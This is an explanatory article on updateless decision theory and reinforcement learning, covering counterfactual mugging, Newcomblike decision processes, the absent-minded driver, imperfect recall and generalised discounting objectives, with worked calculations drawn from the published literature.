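# Updateless reinforcement learning: optimising the whole policy rather than each action

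## What does it mean to choose a policy instead of an action?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards, which are numbers that score the outcomes of its actions. The agent observes its situation, acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards later. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play board games, steer robots and answer questions. The usual methods judge each action by the reward likely to follow it.

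An updateless objective ranks whole policies by the reward expected before the agent has observed anything. It therefore also counts reward that came earlier, or that would have come had events gone differently, if that reward depended on the agent's policy. The word "updateless" comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and the idea developed in 2009 and 2010 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. For most tasks, ranking whole policies leads to the same behaviour as choosing each action separately, but the two can differ.

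### States, rewards and policies

A *state* describes the agent's situation completely enough that knowing more about the past would not help predict what comes next. In each state the agent takes an *action*, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the *reward*. The agent's *history* is everything it has observed and done so far. An agent that cannot see the full state can base its choice only on its history.

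An *episode* is a stretch of interaction, such as one game of chess, whose rewards are assumed to depend only on what happens within it. The *return* is the total reward of an episode. This total is often discounted, meaning that a reward arriving t steps into the episode is multiplied by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The *reward-to-go* is the part of the return that arrives from the present action onward.

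A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after every history the agent might observe, so a chess policy includes replies to openings that no opponent ever plays. The *action value*, written q, is the expected reward-to-go after taking a given action and then following the policy.

Suppose a robot has two days and a half-charged battery. On Monday it can work, which earns 4 and drains the battery, or charge, which earns nothing and fills the battery. On Tuesday, working earns 2 with a drained battery and 10 with a full one, while resting earns 1 in either state, so the robot should work whatever it did on Monday. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 per day, the action value on Monday is 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8 for working and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for charging, so the robot should charge. If γ is below 0.5, the robot should work on Monday instead, because 4 + 2γ is then larger than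 10γ.

The robot has two actions in each of three states, so it has eight deterministic policies to choose from. Two of them tie for best, with a return of 9. They differ only in what the robot would do on Tuesday with a drained battery, a state that neither policy ever reaches. In an ordinary environment, this kind of difference has no effect on the return.

### Why the distinction usually seems idle

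Finding the robot's best policy did not take a comparison of all eight. It was enough to solve Tuesday first and then to treat the best Tuesday values as fixed numbers when comparing Monday's actions. The mathematician Richard Bellman made this into a general principle in the 1950s: whatever the first action was, the remaining actions of a best policy must themselves be best from the state where the first action led. As a formula, for the best policy,

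q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, r is the reward that follows, and s′ is the next state. E is the expected value over any randomness, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′.

The principle holds in any *Markov decision process*, an environment in which the probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. If a policy reaches some state and takes an action there with less than the highest action value, switching to the highest-valued action raises the reward-to-go from that state. The switch doesn't change the chance of reaching the state, the reward earned on the way there, or the reward earned on paths that never pass through it. The original policy therefore could not have been the best from the start of the episode.

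An agent in such an environment can take the best action in each state without comparing whole policies, which leaves far fewer quantities to evaluate. With twenty states and two actions in each, there are 1,048,576 deterministic policies but only forty action values.

Philosophers call the same property dynamic consistency. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, says that a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to do what the plan prescribes at each point of choice. People often break this rule. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who values 100 dollars in a week as much as 200 dollars in two weeks but, when the payments are about a year away, would much rather wait the extra week for the 200. Their later choice can then conflict with their plan, even though only the date has changed. Discounting by a constant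 factor γ avoids this because a week's delay always shrinks a reward by the same proportion.

Consistency can also fail without odd discounting. The swap argument assumed that changing the action in one state does not change the rewards on any other path.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example in which that assumption fails is counterfactual mugging (Nesov, 2009). A being called Omega, which predicts choices perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads, it gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears about the game after the coin has come up tails.

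| Policy | On tails | On heads | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −100 | +10,000 | 4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy by 4,950 dollars. After tails, paying only loses 100 dollars, so its action value is −100, while the action value of refusing is 0. An agent that takes the best action in each state therefore refuses, and ends up with the worse policy. The swap argument fails because switching from "pay" to "refuse" raises the reward-to-go on tails but also forfeits 10,000 dollars on heads, a path that never passes through the tails state. The robot's plans for a battery state it never reached had no effect on its reward, but here an agent that sees heads is paid only if its policy is to pay on tails.

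An agent that follows either of the two main schools of decision theory would not pay at this point. Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause, treating the choice as an outside intervention with no causes of its own. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by the outcome the agent should expect if it takes them, given everything it has observed. Under both theories, paying on tails loses 100 dollars and refusing loses nothing.

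Earlier on, the answers differ. As LessWrong describes it, an evidential agent that could bind itself before learning the result would normally bind itself to pay. For a causal agent the timing is more delicate. Before Omega has scanned it in order to make the prediction, the prediction still lies downstream of its commitment, and it commits to paying. Once the scan exists it refuses, even if nobody has yet revealed the coin. (All this supposes that the agent gives no credence to being, itself, the simulation inside Omega's prediction. An agent that takes that possibility seriously can come round to paying under either theory.)

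### Updateless decision theory

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), published five months after Nesov's post, was the first statement of a theory under which the agent pays. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that receives all its memories and sensory data as input and has to return an output. The world is a program that calls this algorithm, possibly in several places. Choosing an output determines what happens everywhere the world calls the algorithm with that input and everywhere something else computes the same answer, including in Omega's prediction.

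Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code, with heads and tails swapped from Nesov's version and a starting balance of 100 dollars. Working through the code by hand with a perfect predictor shows that the paying algorithm finishes with 0 dollars on one side of the coin and 10,100 on the other, an average of 5,050. The refusing algorithm finishes with 100 either way, so the gap is the same 4,950. Dai requires only that choosing to pay makes a prediction of paying sufficiently more likely, so Omega need not be perfect. With these payoffs, "sufficiently" means by more than one percentage point (a calculation not in Dai's post).

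The algorithm never discards the worlds that its input has ruled out. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) applies this to the mugging, arguing that the agent's decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, that the two have equal weight, and that learning that this is the tails world changes neither fact.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, despite the name, which Dai's post did not yet use. Another of Dai's examples shows how. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the algorithm states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The best rule, averaged over all the orders in which the balls might come out, is to answer with the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Bayesian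 updating gives the same answers, but the algorithm reaches them by choosing the map from observations to answers that scores best overall. An updateless agent's *actions* therefore depend on what it sees, although its standard for judging policies does not.

Dai's original version still chose one output at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it out precisely. On receiving input X, the algorithm computes for every possible output Y the sum

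Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

over all the courses E that the world might take. U(E) is the utility of that course, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of that course if the algorithm were to return Y upon receiving X. The algorithm then returns the Y with the largest sum. X appears in the formula only to mark which answer is up for decision.

In February 2010 Dai published a correction, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, because an agent using this version can fail to coordinate with itself. LessWrong gives another coin game as an example. Someone shows the agent the result of a toss and offers it a choice of 10 or 20 dollars. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. The agent should take the 20 in both cases. But an agent that decides only about the side it sees has to treat its choice on the other side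 as an unknown. Suppose it believes with probability p that it would take the 10 there. Then taking the 10 here is worth 10p and taking the 20 is worth 20(1 − p), so it takes the 10 whenever p is above two thirds (again a calculation from the stated payoffs). If it holds that belief whichever side it sees, it takes the 10 in both cases, which confirms the belief and leaves it with 10 dollars instead of 20.

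The corrected version, UDT1.1, decides everything at once. In McAllister's notation it computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

for every map f from inputs to outputs, finds the best one, f*, and on receiving X simply returns f*(X). In the coin game there are four such maps. Taking 20 on both sides is worth 20, taking 10 on both sides is worth 10, and the two mixed maps are worth nothing. A map from inputs to outputs is a policy in the sense defined above, one without randomisation, and "best by the agent's prior beliefs" is what "updateless" will mean from here on.

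### Should the agent pay?

Nesov left it as an open question whether handing over the 100 dollars is an example of winning.

One argument for paying is that the agent would have wanted to commit to it in advance. Had it known of the game, it would gladly have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit 1,000 dollars if it ever refused Omega. Nesov's agent gets no such chance, but an agent whose way of deciding already leads it to pay doesn't need the contract. One commenter under the post asks the reader to imagine that the coin came up heads and Omega gives them nothing because it foresaw a refusal. Anyone in that position would wish to be the kind of agent that pays, which means paying when tails comes up. An engineering argument on LessWrong is that a dynamically inconsistent AI system has an incentive to modify itself so that its later choices match its earlier plans. Self-modification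 is risky, so it would be safer to build a system whose plans and choices never conflicted.

The pattern also doesn't depend on perfect predictors. In an example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to beat up Bob if he steals from her. If he steals anyway, carrying out the threat only leaves her worse off. Standard game theory therefore rules out the threat, because it requires every player's strategy to be best from each point of the game onward. This "subgame-perfect" condition is closely related to Bellman's principle. But if Bob rarely steals from people who follow through, Alice is better off overall being such a person, even though she occasionally has to carry out the threat. The drawback is that an updateless agent may carry out violence that no longer achieves anything.

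The case for refusing is that the coin did not land heads. Nesov stipulates that the deal will never recur, so the agent cannot justify paying by pointing to future deals. He also makes the coin deterministic, so even someone who believes in many parallel worlds must accept that it landed tails in practically all of them. The odds were even only because the agent did not know the result, and now it does. On this view, the figure of 4,950 dollars was correct before the agent learned the result but is irrelevant to its choice now. LessWrong's entry on the problem notes that the forum's slogan, that rationalists should win, can support refusal, because an agent that refuses ends up 100 dollars richer in the actual world than one that pays.

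Payers do better on average, but that does not settle the matter either. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains the orthodox position with a version of Newcomb's problem, another puzzle about a predictor. On this view, most people who choose irrationally in that problem get rich and most who choose rationally do not, because the set-up rewards a disposition to choose badly. Someone who defends refusing to pay Omega can say that Omega rewards the same disposition.

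Intuition is not much help, because it changes with the details. A commenter under Nesov's post describes a friend who buys one of the last two tickets in a 10,000-dollar lottery on your behalf, loses, and asks for his 100 dollars back. Most people would probably pay him. But as others replied, he is a friend you will deal with again, and nothing indicates that he would have given the winnings only to someone willing to cover the loss. Another commenter has Omega ask for fifteen murders instead of money, in return for a great benefit to humanity if the coin had landed heads. Far fewer people feel drawn to comply, though the structure is the same.

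A more technical objection in the same thread adds a second being, No-mega, that gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega. Whether paying is the best policy then depends on the agent's prior probability of meeting each being. One commenter calculated that paying is better if the probability of No-mega is below 9/29, but used a loss one tenth the size of the prize. With Nesov's actual payoffs, the threshold is 99/299, or about 33 per cent. An agent that rules out No-mega because it has met Omega is using an observation to discard a possibility, and it needs some reason why it may not also discard heads because it saw tails. Choosing the best policy by the prior therefore requires specifying which beliefs belong to the prior.

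Part of the disagreement disappears once it is clear who is choosing. A comment under Dai's post describes the agent's creator, who writes the program before the toss and could in principle fill in a table with the best output for every input. The creator would enter "pay", since that entry maximises the creator's expected utility at the time of writing. Someone who thinks it irrational to pay after seeing tails can agree with this, because which policy to install and which action to take are different questions. Schwarz's principle of dynamic consistency would require the same answer to both, but that principle is what is in dispute. Schwarz himself finds that an attractive form of causal decision theory violates it. People who train a reinforcement learner are in the creator's position, because they fix the objective before the agent has observed anything.

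## When do the best policy and the best actions come apart?

A creator who picks the policy in advance and an agent that picks each action as it comes will usually choose the same actions. If the discount factor is constant, two conditions guarantee this: the policy affects reward only through the actions the agent takes, and the agent forgets nothing. The swap argument behind Bellman's principle needs both conditions. Counterfactual mugging violates the first. The second gives every history its own entry in the policy, so the agent can change its action after one history without changing any others.

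### When updating costs nothing

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) state the standard result that if an agent remembers everything it has observed and done, a strategy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent. A strategy is time consistent if, at every point the agent reaches, no other plan for the remainder has a higher expected payoff. Payoffs in their model depend only on what happens, so the first condition holds automatically.

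It is easy to assume that condition without noticing, as an exchange on an AI alignment forum in December 2015 shows. *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning* (IAFF-User-111, 2015), a draft posted there, set updateless decision theory in a reinforcement learning framework. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the decision theories do not differ in this setting. What the agent would do after observing X affects only what happens after observing X, so it makes no difference whether the agent updates on X. He saw a possible exception when the agent forgets. If it has no record of its past states, its choices affect both the future and what it should believe about where it is now.

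The author answered that the draft's model was a distribution P(ζ | π), the probability of a whole trajectory ζ given a policy π, which can contain non-causal correlations between the policy and the rest of the world. Christiano agreed. He had thought the model was a causal one that maps each state and action to the next state, which would rule out any influence of the policy except through actions.

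The usual assumption is that an agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) call this dualism in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. It holds for a chess program, but it can fail for an agent that is part of the world it acts on, where others may have read its source code or be running copies of it.

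### An environment that responds to the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with self-driving cars. Suppose that, in an experiment, a car picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each morning. Other drivers do not know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same either way. The experiment will probably favour careful driving, because the fall in accidents outweighs the longer journeys. Now suppose a company deploys thousands of careful cars. People learn that these cars rarely take risks, and start to cut them off and deny them right of way. Journeys become much longer than in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The paper cites reports of real drivers bullying timid automated cars in this way.

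To describe such cases they define the *Newcomblike decision process*. Like a Markov decision process, it has states, actions and a discount factor. But the next state is drawn from a rule T(s, a, π) and the reward from a rule R(s, a, s′, π), where π is the agent's entire policy. Both rules also cover actions that the policy never takes, so one can ask what such an action would earn.

A policy can affect the return through the agent's actions and through the environment's response to the policy itself. Let F(x, y) be the expected return when the agent acts by policy x and the environment responds to policy y. In a Markov decision process, F does not vary with y. If the environment responds to the policy the agent follows, the expected return is F(x, x), and the best policy is the x that maximises it. An agent that takes the environment as given and looks for the best actions instead compares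 F(x, y) for different x with y fixed. The daily experiment with the car makes this comparison. The company's decision about what to deploy depends on F(careful, careful) and F(aggressive, aggressive), which the experiment never measures.

The name "Newcomblike" comes from Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has filled the opaque box only if it expected the agent to leave the other one. Bell and colleagues use smaller payoffs, 10 for a full opaque box and 5 for the transparent one:

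| | Environment responds to "take one box" | Environment responds to "take both" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both | 15 | 5 |

Taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking one box in either column. But when the prediction matches the agent's actual policy, only the top left and bottom right cells are possible, and in those cells taking one box yields 10 while taking both yields 5.

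Policies that randomise fill in the middle. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p as well. One-boxing then yields 10p and two-boxing yields 5 + 10p, so two-boxing has the higher action value whatever p is. The policy as a whole yields

p · 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is largest when p = 1. In the two-argument form, with x and y as probabilities of one-boxing, F(x, y) = 5 − 5x + 10y (a rearrangement of the published payoffs). Acting more often on one box costs 5 per unit of probability, and having the environment expect it gains 10. Counterfactual mugging has the same form, with F(x, y) = 5,000y − 50x if x and y are probabilities of paying. Bellman's equation fails in such cases. The best policy in Newcomb's problem takes an action worth 10 although another is worth 15.

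Whether the best actions make up the best policy depends largely on what the predictor predicts. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of the problem it predicts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. An ordinary Markov decision process can represent that version, because the chance of a full box depends only on the action taken. With 90 per cent accuracy and the payoffs above, one-boxing is worth 9 and two-boxing 6 (a calculation not in the paper), so judging each action by its average reward leads to the best policy. Bell and colleagues think their own version is more realistic for AI, because a program can draw its actions pseudo-randomly, and someone with its source code can predict the probabilities without predicting the draw.

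The best policy and the best actions can agree even when the environment responds to the policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city where he expects to find the agent, who can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Escaping is worth 10 and dying 0. If the agent stays with probability p, staying yields 10(1 − p) and fleeing yields 10p. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, and at p = 1/2 both actions are worth 5, so the agent has no reason to change. Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if it uses only actions that are best given that the environment responds to that same policy. The coin toss is ratifiable, unlike one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

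Learning the facts can also leave an agent worse off in these environments. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. An evidential agent would take one box if it could not look. If it looks, it will take both, because it will know what the box contains. It therefore avoids looking. Even an evidential agent that treats its whole future policy as evidence avoids looking, because it would still update on what it saw. An updateless agent can look without harm, since its policy is to take one box whatever it finds.

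### Forgetting: the absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, which involves no predictor, a driver sits in a bar late at night, planning the trip home. The second exit of the highway leads home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and continuing past both exits leads to a motel, worth 1. The driver cannot tell the two exits apart and will not remember having passed one.

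Because both intersections look the same, the policy has only one entry, the probability p of continuing. The expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing yields 1, always exiting yields 0, and a coin toss at each intersection yields 1.25. Randomising helps because the driver needs to do different things at two places that look identical. Piccione and Rubinstein call this condition *absentmindedness*: the agent can face the same situation twice on one path and not know it. Without it, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

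The trouble starts on the road. Take a driver who cannot randomise and has planned to continue, which is worth 1. On reaching an intersection, the driver thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now looks worth 2. The driver wants to abandon the plan, although reaching an intersection was certain from the start and nobody's preferences have changed. (A driver who would exit, however, can only ever be at the first intersection, where exiting is worth nothing. The reasoning goes round in a circle.)

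Randomising does not remove the conflict. Under the best policy, the driver reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three in five intersection visits are to the first. A driver who therefore believes he is at the first intersection with probability 3/5, and chooses a new probability p of continuing for the rest of the journey, would pick 1/3 instead of 2/3. The only policy he would not change when re-planning this way is to continue with probability 4/9. Its expected value at the bar, before the trip, is 32/27, or about 1.19 (calculated from the same payoffs).

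An agent can run into similar trouble without facing the same situation twice. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, the agent learns which of two results a chance event had, and can stop or go on. If it goes on, it forgets the result and must choose left or right. The best plan is to stop after the first result, and to go on and choose right after the second. But once the agent has seen the first result, it would rather go on and choose left. Because it will forget the result, a policy of choosing left would also apply after the second result, where left is the wrong choice. As in counterfactual mugging, one entry in the policy covers two branches, and an agent that knows which branch it is on has a reason to neglect the other.

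### Can reasoning at the intersection recover the best policy?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the bar and on the road do differ, but that no paradox follows. On their account the driver at an intersection controls only the present action and takes behaviour at the other intersection as given. Piccione and Rubinstein analyse the same idea, which took shape partly in discussions with Aumann. Suppose the driver believes with probability 3/5 that this is the first intersection, and expects to continue with probability 2/3 if there is another. Then

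- exiting is worth 3/5 · 0 + 2/5 · 4 = 8/5;
- continuing is worth 3/5 · (1/3 · 4 + 2/3 · 1) + 2/5 · 1 = 8/5.

The driver is indifferent, so has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal policy passes this test. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann and colleagues add that absentmindedness can change probabilities even without new information. This answers the objection that the driver has learned nothing on the way.

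The proof assumes that a driver who thinks the second intersection may be the first also thinks the first may be the second. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops this assumption and constructs a case in which an optimal policy fails the test.

Passing the test does not make a policy optimal either. Dai (2009), in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, points this out and asks why the driver should not just recompute the best plan at each intersection and follow it, which is what updateless decision theory does in this problem. Dai's algorithm receives a fresh random input at each intersection and exits on a third of the possible inputs. It never uses the probability of being at the first intersection. In the comments, Dai concedes that leaving this probability out is not very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

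Whether the driver can use the probability depends on how they assign it and on what they think their choice changes. Philosophers have two main rules for assigning beliefs about where or when one is. The rules take their names from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether Beauty wakes once or twice, with no memory of an earlier waking. *Thirders* count wakings and give probability 1/3 to the side of the coin that wakes her once, while *halvers* keep that probability at 1/2. Under the driver's best policy, the probability of being at the first intersection is 3/5 for a thirder and 2/3 for a halver. A causal driver assumes the choice affects only what they do at the current intersection, while an evidential driver expects to do the same at both.

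| How the driver reasons | Probability of continuing | Expected payoff from the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, thirding | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Evidential, halving | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Causal, halving | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Evidential, thirding | 0.53 | 1.28 |

The 0.53 comes from a commenter under Dai's post. The 0.74 and the payoffs in the last two rows are calculations from Piccione and Rubinstein's numbers, not published results. (The evidential thirder here revises the belief about location along with p. Piccione and Rubinstein's re-planner, who ended at 4/9, kept it fixed.)

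The commenters found the error in the last row. A trip through both intersections involves two visits but earns only one reward. Thirding counts that trip twice, and evidential choice already treats one decision as governing both visits, so the trip gets double weight. A causal thirder also counts the trip twice but considers changing only one action at a time, and these two effects cancel. A causal halver counts the trip once and considers changing only one action at a time, so it misses part of the effect of changing the policy.

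Betting exposes the same errors. In a set-up like Sleeping Beauty's, Piccione and Rubinstein offer a halver a bet at every waking that wins $1.10 if the coin landed on the single-waking side and loses $1 otherwise. Each bet looks favourable, but together they win $1.10 or lose $2 with equal probability, an average loss of 45 cents. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) credits Hitchcock with a set of bets that exploits causal halvers and Briggs with one that exploits evidential thirders. It also cites a more elaborate set, from Conitzer, that exploits evidential agents. For these agents, a choice in one situation is also evidence about what they do in similar situations, which can spoil the match between evidential reasoning and halving. The evidential halver's success in the table therefore depends on the choice being evidence only about visits to exactly the same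 situation.

### An optimum or only an equilibrium

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) examines how the two successful pairings relate to optimal policies in general. Each pairing defines an equilibrium, which is a policy that the agent would not want to change in any situation it reaches. Every optimal policy is an equilibrium for the evidential halver, and every equilibrium for the evidential halver is also one for the causal thirder. However, some equilibria for the evidential halver are not optimal, and some equilibria for the causal thirder are not equilibria for the evidential halver.

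The running example shows both gaps. The agent chooses among L, C and R in one situation, which it may face twice, and between X and Y in another. If it takes L, R, X and Y with probabilities l, r, x and y, its expected payoff is 5lrx + ry.

The policy of always choosing C and X is worth 0. A causal thirder would keep it, because earning the 5 takes one L and one R, and a single departure from C never supplies both. An evidential halver would switch to an even mix of L and R. Always choosing R and Y is worth 1, and both kinds of agent would keep that policy because each choice is best given the other. The optimal policy mixes L and R evenly, chooses X, and is worth 5/4. To reach it from R and Y, the agent must change two entries of its policy together. Dai's 2010 correction to updateless decision theory was meant to address this kind of failure.

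The derivative of expected return with respect to the probability of an action in some situation equals the expected number of visits to that situation times the value a causal thirder gives the action. A policy is therefore an equilibrium for the causal thirder exactly when it meets the first-order conditions for a maximum, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Roughly, this means that no small change to the policy increases the return in proportion to the size of the change. The policy need not even be a local maximum. Starting from C and X, shifting a small probability ε evenly to L and R gains 5ε²/4, which does not affect the derivative at the starting point.

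The identity holds because the driver affects the payoff only through actions taken at the two intersections. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy also affects the payoff through a prediction that none of its actions cause, so causal thirding does not help. It would help if the predictor simulated the agent once and the agent could not tell whether it was the simulated copy. Choosing one box would then add 10 to the real payoff if the agent is the copy and subtract 5 if it is not. A causal agent that assigns probability one half to each possibility, and cares about the real payoff either way, takes one box. (This is a calculation from Bell and colleagues' payoffs.) Prediction therefore resembles forgetting only when the predictor's model of the agent counts as another place where the agent might be.

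When the agent has perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but Tewolde and colleagues show that the task is NP-hard with imperfect recall. This means that no efficient general method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. The task remains hard even when the agent has only one kind of situation to decide about and the decision tree is three steps deep. Equilibria for the causal thirder are easier to approximate, because one can search for them with gradient methods. A follow-up paper, *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), extends the analysis of both kinds of equilibrium to games with several players.

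Designers sometimes have good reasons to build agents that forget. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention medical systems that must delete a patient's data after use, and simulated safety tests, which work only if the agent cannot tell a test from the real world or remember having been in one. They generated 61 problems, including some modelled on these uses, and compared ways of solving them. A commercial solver that guarantees the optimum finished only on tiny instances. The other methods searched only for causal equilibria. Among these, regret matching, which shifts probability toward actions that would have done better so far, was often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent. Its policies had returns at least as high as those from gradient descent, and often strictly higher, so two methods that both stop at an equilibrium can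 produce different returns.

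## What exactly must an updateless objective count?

Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging each involve one choice and one payoff. Most reinforcement learning tasks have many decisions and many rewards, so an objective has to specify how much each reward counts in each decision. In 2019 the alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed a notation for this.

### A weight for every decision and reward

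Number the decisions and rewards from 0, so that reward i arrives straight after decision i. A *generalised objective* assigns a weight f_n(i) to every pair, which is how much reward i matters when the agent makes decision n. At decision n the agent picks the action with the largest value of

Σ f_n(i) · E[r_i],

where the sum runs over all the rewards in the episode. The notation leaves open how to compute the expectation, and that gap will matter shortly.

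The table shows three such objectives. The numbers are the weights at decision 2, after rewards 0 and 1 have arrived. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Objective | f_n(i) | r₀ | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next reward only | 1 if i = n, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted future reward | γ^(i−n) if i ≥ n, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Fixed weights over all times | γ^i | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

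Demski calls an objective dynamically consistent if f_n(i) depends only on i, and *myopic* otherwise. Multiplying all of a decision's weights by the same positive number never changes the choice, so only relative weights matter. Dividing the bottom row by 0.81 gives 1.23, 1.11, 1, 0.9 and 0.81. From reward 2 onward, these are the weights ordinary reinforcement learning uses for discounted future reward, so the two objectives differ only in how they treat rewards that came before the decision.

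If the weights on rewards are fixed, the agent must still count early rewards when it makes later decisions, because reward 0 matters at decision 0 and its weight may not change afterwards. Early rewards even count for more than current ones, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward from ten steps ago has 2.87 times the weight of one arriving now. This usually has no effect on what the agent chooses, because nothing it does at decision 2 can change reward 0. It affects the choice only if reward 0 depended on what the policy prescribes for decision 2, for instance because somebody predicted that decision.

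An agent can be impatient without being myopic in this sense. Cheung (2024), in an encyclopedia entry on discounting, shows that someone who discounts exponentially can consistently prefer a smaller, sooner reward at every date. Under hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by one plus the delay, preferences can change as the rewards get closer. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 5 at step 10 or 8 at step 12. At step 0 these are worth 5/11 = 0.45 and 8/13 = 0.62, so it plans to wait. At step 10 they are worth 5 and 8/3 = 2.67, so it takes the 5.

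Demski points out that the same hyperbolic curve becomes consistent if the agent measures every delay from one fixed starting date. At step 10 the two rewards are then still worth 0.45 and 0.62. The inconsistency comes from measuring delays afresh at each decision. Exponential discounting stays consistent even then, because it discounts every step by the same factor.

Even exponential discounting loses this tolerance when an agent pursues several goals with different discount factors. Suppose goal A has a discount factor of 0.9 and goal B has 0.5, and at step 3 the agent must choose between 1 unit of A and 2 units of B. Measured from step 0, A is worth 0.73 and B is worth 0.25, but if the clock restarts at step 3, A is worth 1 and B is worth 2. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) proves from a set of axioms that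 no reward depending only on the current state and action can combine such goals in general. The combined reward must also depend on the past. In this example, a count of the steps so far would be enough.

Some myopic objectives are harmless or even useful. Demski's list includes one that gives every reward in the current episode a weight of 1 and all others 0. Its weights are fixed within an episode, so late decisions still count early rewards, and ignoring other episodes does no harm as long as episodes do not affect one another. An objective that counts only the next reward can suit a system that makes predictions, because its designers want it to answer each question accurately, even when a worse answer would make the next question easier. Other objectives on the list are self-defeating, such as one that gives reward i a weight of 1 in decision i and −1 in decision i + 1.

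### Why consistent weights are not enough

Demski also describes an agent that discounts exponentially but whose choices still conflict with its plans. The agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, with long gaps between rounds. The predictor knows about as much about the agent's behaviour as the agent does, so it can predict the policy but not a random deviation from it. Like most learners, the agent occasionally tries a random action to learn what works. These trials suggest that the contents of the opaque box do not depend on the action, which makes taking both boxes look better.

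Reputation still gives the agent one reason to take only the opaque box. If it takes both today, the predictor may leave the opaque box empty next time. Suppose the payoffs are again 10 for a full opaque box and 5 for the transparent one, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. A loss of 10 six steps from now counts as 5.31 today, which is more than the 5 the agent gains by taking both boxes. Seven steps from now, the same loss counts as only 4.78, so the agent takes both boxes every time if the rounds are seven or more steps apart.

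These calculations are illustrative, since Demski argues only that for any discounting, some gap is wide enough. The threshold is also seven steps if a single lapse empties every later box, because the agent then gets 5 per round instead of 10, and the discounted losses at that spacing total 4.58. Weaker discounting requires a wider gap, so at 0.99 per step the rounds must be at least 69 steps apart.

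This agent wants to take both boxes only in the round it is playing now. It would prefer to take one box in all later rounds, and would gladly bind itself to do so. These preferences count against a reply Demski considers, that the agent is right to give up a larger future reward for a smaller present one because it discounts the future.

The reply also conflicts with the payoffs. If the predictor responds to the policy, always taking one box yields 10 per round and always taking both yields 5. The first policy therefore has the higher total under any positive weighting of the rounds, so no amount of impatience can justify taking both. The agent's mistake is to compute the expectation E[r_i] as if its policy had no effect on the contents of the box in front of it.

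Conversely, an agent that cares only about its own timestep can act as though it cared about later ones. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing a button gives the agent a reward of 1 now but takes away 10 at the next timestep. An agent that values only its present reward may still leave the button alone if it expects the agent before it to have reasoned in the same way. If it holds back, it expects that the previous agent did too and so spared it the loss of 10, which leaves it 9 better off than if both had pressed. This reasoning, in which an agent assumes that similar agents will choose as it does, is usually called *superrationality*. Demski warns that myopic objectives stay myopic only if an agent's separate decisions are not coordinated in this way.

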